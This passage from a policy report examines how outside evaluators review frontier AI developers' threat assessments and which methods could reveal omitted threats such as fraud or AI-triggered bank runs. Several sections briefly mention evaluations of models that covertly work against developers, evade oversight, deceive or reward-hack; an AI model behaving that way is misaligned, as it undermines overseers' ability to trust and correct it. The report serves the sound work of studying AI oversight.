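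| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with tools like those of internal risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
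| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts | Controls its report, but can publish nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
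| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's evaluators have much less freedom to look around than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce, one of those evaluators, says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said those conversations "help you find your blind spots."

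Her objection matters for which threats get covered, because an employee who thinks OpenAI wrongly dismissed a threat might mention it to an evaluator over lunch. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

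The projects' subjects are a bigger obstacle. All four projects at OpenAI concern models that act against people's intentions or evade oversight. Transluce's comes closest to reviewing coverage, because it will examine what the company's alignment evaluations miss. These evaluations test for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce might find that OpenAI tests too little for manipulation in conversation, which would be useful because the company publishes no tier for that threat. But its brief does not cover why fraud is missing from the Preparedness Framework.

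OpenAI had already published, on 22 September, four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI admits that this scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

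METR's position at Anthropic offers the best chance of widening the list of threats. "Practices" could include how the company selects threats, and METR can question the people who select them. It could also ask for records that would help explain an omission. But METR may have other priorities. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes assessments of misalignment, whether a developer can control its own agents, and how much AI speeds up research. These subjects are important and METR knows them well, but Anthropic already lists them.

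### How often companies respond

Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied whether companies visibly act on outsiders' findings in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

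The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response for 154 of the 179 (86%). A company counted as responding only if it documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The researchers would record no response if a company fixed a weakness quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the problem. They might not count a revised judgement, such as Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment, as a response either. The 86% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored findings.

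The researchers defined a hazard using the developers' frameworks, so a finding that a chatbot helped swindlers would probably not count if no framework included fraud. The low rate of visible responses therefore concerns threats that developers have publicly agreed to take seriously. An evaluator who reports a different kind of threat has less leverage, because the company has made no commitment that the evaluator can hold it to.

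Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would also help with threats missing from the list. If a reviewer proposed adding bank runs, the developer would have to accept the proposal or publish its reason for refusing, which others could then judge.

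### Audits required by law

The Illinois law SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The same section requires a developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. An auditor can check that the framework includes this description, but the audit clause does not expressly require the auditor to judge whether the company has overlooked a possible catastrophe.

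A statutory audit has an advantage over the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI because the developer cannot cancel it when the questions become awkward. Whether it widens the list of threats depends on the rules legislators write. If the rules required developers to search for new threats and record those they rejected, an auditor could demand to see the record. Without that requirement, a company could pass its audit every year with the same short list of threats.

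### Reviewers' money, training and access

Developers still run most of the evaluations they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators are visible across developers, and developers fund some of them. These findings depend on what companies and evaluators disclose, so they may miss outside work and financial ties.

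Evaluators can refuse fees and still depend on a developer's goodwill. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Goodfire has a closer connection to OpenAI. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Zvi thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work.

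Despite its dependence, METR published its finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and did so in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked for a list of rejected threats and OpenAI said no, the public would at least learn of the refusal.

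Rules about money are less able to correct for the training that reviewers and developers share. When METR reviews a developer's safety work, it works within an approach it helped create. Its staff and Anthropic's safety researchers can disagree sharply about the rate of acceleration and still agree that acceleration is what they should measure.

Reviewers also have little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Reviewers under that pressure are unlikely to look for unrelated threats.

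Secrecy weakens the published results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Anthropic had no such veto over the November assessment, but METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

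*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this control to the companies' possession of the data, logs and models. This lets them largely decide what outsiders assess, who assesses it, who pays and what becomes public. It explains why reviews of tests are weak better than it explains why threats are left out, because evidence about a harm such as fraud often exists outside the companies.

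Deep access becomes important for finding out why a threat is missing. An investigator who knows banking could propose the bank run without any access to a developer. METR could then use its access to find out whether anyone at Anthropic had considered it. Anthropic's current rules would let both publish their views, but guarantee a place only for the evaluator. Adding a fifth topic to external reviews would at least require that evaluator to check whether the report omits any threat that meets its own selection criteria.

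## Which methods bring in threats that the producer would leave out?

Several methods can help a reviewer find threats missing from a report, and they address different reasons for leaving threats out. Going through a system part by part helps when nobody has thought of a threat. Anonymous surveys help when people hesitate to contradict their colleagues or employer. Records of past incidents help when a company has dismissed a harm that is already common.

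There is little evidence that these methods add threats to a list, because researchers have tried most of them only in demonstrations or in other industries. The best evidence comes from incident records, which suggest that developers and academics both pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. No method helps much if its users have the same training as the people who wrote the original list.

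### Hazard analysis

Developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying threats. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that none of these frameworks described a systematic method in any detail. People in a workshop can easily focus on threats they already had in mind. Hazard analysis requires them to go through a system in a fixed order, including the parts that nobody suspects of posing a threat.

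One form of it, probabilistic risk assessment, became established in spaceflight and nuclear power. Engineers break a possible accident into steps and estimate how likely each step is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give assessors a catalogue with four headings: an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access and tools that let it act, and the parts of life it could affect. For each entry, the assessors:

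1. imagine this one feature at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible;
2. consider harm from the system doing something well as well as harm from its mistakes;
3. write out the chain of events that leads to the harm;
4. rate the harm on a six-level scale of severity and a nine-level scale of likelihood;
5. record their evidence and assumptions before moving on.

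Assessors can also work backwards from a harm to the features that would make it possible, which is probably how they would find the invented bank run. Wisakanto and colleagues give AI-driven destabilisation of financial markets as one example of a hazard to work back from. A team that starts there has to ask what could make a bank fail, and anyone who knows banking will soon mention panicking savers. A team that starts from a model's skill at conversation might think only of scams and propaganda.

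Some threats come from a combination of features, such as imitating a voice and having access to a telephone network. The framework therefore lets assessors examine features in pairs, but the work grows quickly, because ten features make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. Well-known threats still have an advantage, because assessors rely partly on the literature and prominent threat models to decide which chains to develop. The method's workbook was still an early version in its first user tests, so there is no evidence yet that the method finds threats a workshop would miss.

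In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts first list what the people affected by a system want to avoid losing. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it is not taken, is taken wrongly, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each of these failures could happen. For a hacking test, the diagram would show the model, the people able to stop the test and any route to the internet, and stopping the test would be one of the control actions. STPA might therefore have drawn attention to the danger behind the break-ins of 2026.

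Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and tools that generate images for storyboards. They counted losses of privacy, comfort and creativity as well as deaths and injuries. They also found that retraining or an update can change what an AI system does faster than anyone changes the safeguards, a danger that conventional STPA doesn't usually consider. The work was slow, and for the insulin system alone the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The study did not compare STPA with any other method.

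Better evidence comes from outside AI safety. Mylius describes a pilot on service reliability at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Fixing them in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But finding faults in a service their own company ran is a narrower task than imagining everything people might do with a chatbot.

The weak point of STPA is its list of losses. If only a developer's staff write the list, they may think of losses to the company, such as lawsuits and stolen code, before losses to outsiders, such as a person's savings. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing losses from existing classifications of harm, regulations for the relevant industry, and research with affected communities.

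### Open-ended testing

A developer that tests only for the capabilities on its list will learn little about the others. If a threat needs a test before it can be listed, it never will be, because nobody builds tests for unlisted threats. Open-ended testing counters this because it has no fixed list.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the search by using one AI model, the "scientist", to test another, the "subject". Their program repeated four steps:

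1. It showed the scientist a random sample of the tasks collected so far.
2. The scientist wrote a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers.
3. The program discarded the proposal if it was too similar to existing tasks.
4. The subject attempted the remaining tasks several times, and the program added the results to the collection.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, ranging from puzzles to legal interpretation. Human reviewers considered 92% of them clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less on very difficult tasks. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the possible new tasks.

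GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its particular strengths and failures are now mainly of historical interest. The procedure would work with a newer model, but it lists capabilities rather than threats. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues but could fail to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row, and neither result suggests a way to hurt anyone. A similar search might show that a new model is very good at calming or frightening callers, but someone who understands banks would still have to notice what a criminal could do with that ability.

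The scientist model's training also limits the search, because it determines what counts as interestingly new. When the same model plays both roles, it may overlook its own unusual abilities. The automatic scores are least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the most dangerous new capabilities would probably appear.

### Anonymous panels of experts

In an ordinary meeting, a junior analyst may not want to tell a famous professor or an employer that the list is wrong. The Delphi method removes some of that pressure by collecting opinions anonymously over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first, the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In the second, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the explanations, without names, and could revise their ratings. The third round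 repeated this process. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three.

The resulting ranking differs from the developers' priorities. On a five-point severity scale, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks an average of 3.49, concentration of power 3.47 and false information 3.44. The last two have no separate heading on OpenAI's or Anthropic's core list.

However, the experts in this study could rate only the 24 threats that the organisers had taken from an existing classification. One of these was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Several experts said their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left it out of their main charts. The wording of a question also affected the rankings. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole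 list, but twentieth when specialists rated each risk for severity.

A producer looking for omissions could make the first round an open question. Each expert would name threats before seeing anyone else's list, the organisers would merge the answers, and the later rounds would rate them. The choice of experts would then matter even more. This study required experience in AI research, governance or risk, which would exclude most officials who deal with failing banks. (The sponsor was a bank, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or analysis. The panel judged finance to be one of the three most vulnerable sectors.)

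*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, who thought that useful estimates need people with deep knowledge of both a subject and AI, and that such people are rare. Some researchers therefore ask language models to play the experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. For finding omissions, it may be more practical to bring together an AI researcher and a specialist in another field, such as a banker, than to search for one person who is both.

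### Outside inventories and incident records

A simpler method than any of these is to compare the producer's list of threats with an outside inventory. The producer marks each entry in the inventory as assessed, rejected with a reason, or not mentioned. The entries not mentioned are possible omissions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is probably the largest inventory of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks from published frameworks, and the current version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 subdomains. Only 7% of those documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The comparison also works on a large scale, as in the repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which matched more than 1,000 governance documents to classifications of risks,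 industries and other subjects.

Fraud has its own subdomain, so this check would immediately show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's core lists omit it. The check would be less likely to show that the bank run is missing, because that threat fits under fraud or influence operations but neither heading would make a reader think of it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is compiled from published frameworks, so it omits any threat that none of them mentions. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), this comprehensiveness limits the repository's practical value, because it does not show how to measure any of the risks it lists.

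Incident records come mainly from news reports of harm that has already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists: 2,863 risks that developers described in model documentation on Hugging Face, 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and researchers on governance and effects on society. The largest share of real incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which neither group emphasised. Rao and colleagues single out fraud and manipulation as common harms that both neglected.

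Most of those developers were not leading AI companies, so the result does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic would miss. But academics had neglected the same harms, so consulting them is not enough. A producer that also used incident records would have had reason to look at fraud again.

Incident records can also help a company choose tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes turning incidents involving AI agents into test scenarios and using the records to find gaps in existing tests. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles about incidents to add four categories to an existing classification of remedies. A producer could apply the same procedure to a classification of threats.

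Incident counts, like companies' own misuse reports, are a poor guide to how common each harm is. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of such data. There is also no agreed unit for counting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsolved whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many, so the two million scams in the fraud example could be one entry or two million. These problems matter less for checking whether an assessment has missed a threat, because one well-documented case is enough to show that the threat is real. The more serious limit is that incident databases can't include disasters that have never happened.

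### Working back from an imagined disaster

A pre-mortem can bring out threats that people would otherwise be reluctant to raise. The participants assume that a disaster has already happened and ask what caused it. People who have approved a plan may find it awkward to say that it could fail, and it is easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, works back from a hypothetical first major terrorist attack that depends on AI to mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to it. It ends with two scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. The predictions are a strength because most threat assessments give readers no way to check whether they were wrong.

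The pre-mortem does more to explain known threats than to identify new ones. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these are the main concerns of AI companies and of the American and British government institutes. The authors are academics who don't sell AI models, but they started with the developers' categories and took their definition of a major event from existing AI laws, with the same figures for deaths and damage as California's.

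That was a reasonable choice for a study of terrorism. But a pre-mortem only explains the disaster it starts from, so a producer using one to find omissions would have to choose an unfamiliar disaster. It could ask staff to imagine that a sound bank failed last Tuesday after an AI model made a hundred thousand telephone calls. They would soon have to ask why the telephone company carried the calls, why the bank couldn't reassure its customers and why nobody had tested the model for this. To get disasters that its own staff would not imagine, the producer could ask hospital managers, bank supervisors and election officials to describe the worst day they can think of.

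### Estimating what two lists have missed

Even a producer that used all these methods would not know how many threats it had missed. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They add that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds, because the estimates cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

Software engineers have a similar problem with undiscovered bugs. They use capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between separate samples. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires counts of the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found.

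Suppose two teams list AI threats separately. Team A names 20, team B names 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found half of team A's threats. If it finds half of all threats, its own 15 must be half of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams have named 25 different threats (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 are missing. The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Threats on both lists | Estimated total | Different threats named | Apparently missing |
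|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | About 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 14 | About 21 | 21 | Almost none |

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The teams work independently.
- Every threat is equally easy for a given team to find.
- The number of threats does not change while they work.
- Someone can tell when two entries describe the same threat.

AI threat assessments are likely to break all four. If both teams trained in the same field and read the same papers, the overlap might rise from 10 to 14, and the list would look complete even though both teams had overlooked the same threats. Copying has an even stronger effect, because two copied lists would overlap perfectly. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections in the model documentation they studied were exact duplicates. The opposite error is also possible. A team of biologists and a team of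 bankers might share only three threats, which would suggest that 68 were missing even though the teams had just divided the subject between them.

Matching the entries takes judgement, because "AI-assisted scams" and "fraud using cloned voices" could be one threat or two. If a strict judge rejected two of the ten matches, the estimated number of missing threats would rise from 5 to about 10. The estimate also leaves out any threat so unfamiliar that neither team could have named it.

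The method is well established in software inspection. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the two-reviewer calculation among the most commonly used inspection measures. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), the method helps managers decide whether to continue an inspection, but needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. Engineers have also developed versions with weaker assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four, which differ in whether they allow for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better at finding them.

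Software engineers can check their estimates of the remaining bugs later, when users run into those bugs, but a missing AI threat may not appear for years. An estimate of missing threats is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If the teams' lists overlap only slightly, at least one list is far from complete. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams had different backgrounds and did not copy from the same source.

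### Rules that make omissions harder to hide

A producer can use all of these methods and then ignore the results. Four procedural rules would make that harder, but they are proposals with no record of success in AI threat assessment.

A producer could publish the threats it rejected, with its reasons. Each entry would give the date, the type of person who proposed the threat, the stage at which the producer dropped it and the evidence that would change its mind. An entry for the bank run might read: "Rejected in March 2027 because the failure of one bank falls below our severity threshold. We would reconsider if a panic could plausibly spread to other banks." A bank supervisor could reply that panics often do spread. Publishing rejections counters both ignorance and self-interest, since outsiders could correct mistakes or notice whether the rejections tend to suit the producer. It would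 not reveal a threat nobody had proposed, so outsiders would need a way to submit their own. A company might also give reasons too vague to dispute, such as "insufficient evidence".

If a separate body sets the list of threats, the developer's interests no longer affect that decision. The European code already does this in part. But a developer still controls a lot after someone else has chosen the threats. OpenAI, for example, lists manipulation without publishing a threshold for it. The separate body would also have its own interests and blind spots.

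Reserving part of the testing budget for unlisted threats would help with those that lack a test. A developer could set aside a tenth of the budget and let someone other than the heads of its existing categories decide how to spend it. One year, the money might pay for the play-money test of the bank run. If the model had no effect, the company would have a much better reason to leave bank runs off its list. One objection is that this money would come from tests for pathogens or cyberattacks, while most of the unlisted threats would probably be minor.

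Fixed review dates would prevent a company from rejecting a threat and then forgetting to reconsider it. OpenAI's research list, for instance, has no deadlines. How soon a company should reconsider a threat depends on why it rejected it. If current models were too weak, it should look again with each major release. If it judged that the harm would be too small even with a perfect model, it could wait a year or two.

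Publishing rejected threats seems the best of the four methods to start with. It takes little effort, leaves the decision with the company, and gives outsiders the information they need to judge whether the stricter rules are necessary.

### What a longer list costs

Each threat added to an assessment leaves less time and money for the others. A company with 24 testers can assign six to each of four threats or one to each of 24, but one person cannot build a good biology test alone. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants already thought risk modelling and AI evaluation were short of resources. A company could reduce the time and money each added threat takes by screening many threats briefly each year and testing only a few in depth. Brief screening will miss some dangers, but it is better than leaving those threats unexamined.

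Publication can also spread dangerous ideas. An entry explaining how a model might help someone make an unusual pathogen could be more useful to an attacker than to the public. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A company could describe a rejected biological threat in one general sentence and give the full entry to a government institute. Most of the threats missing from developers' lists don't need this precaution. Criminals already know about fraud, and reading that lonely people can grow attached to chatbots doesn't make anyone more dangerous. It would therefore be hard to believe a company that said its whole list of rejected threats had to stay secret.

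Outside experts can make matters worse if they share the producer's assumptions. A developer that consulted fifty specialists from its own field could claim wide support for a list with the same gaps as before, which would make the list harder to challenge. People from other fields cost more to involve because someone has to teach them what current models can do, and many of their first suggestions will be impractical. A fraud investigator or a psychiatric nurse may need several days of preparation before saying anything useful about a new model, but that preparation is probably a better use of money than consulting another specialist from the developer's own field.
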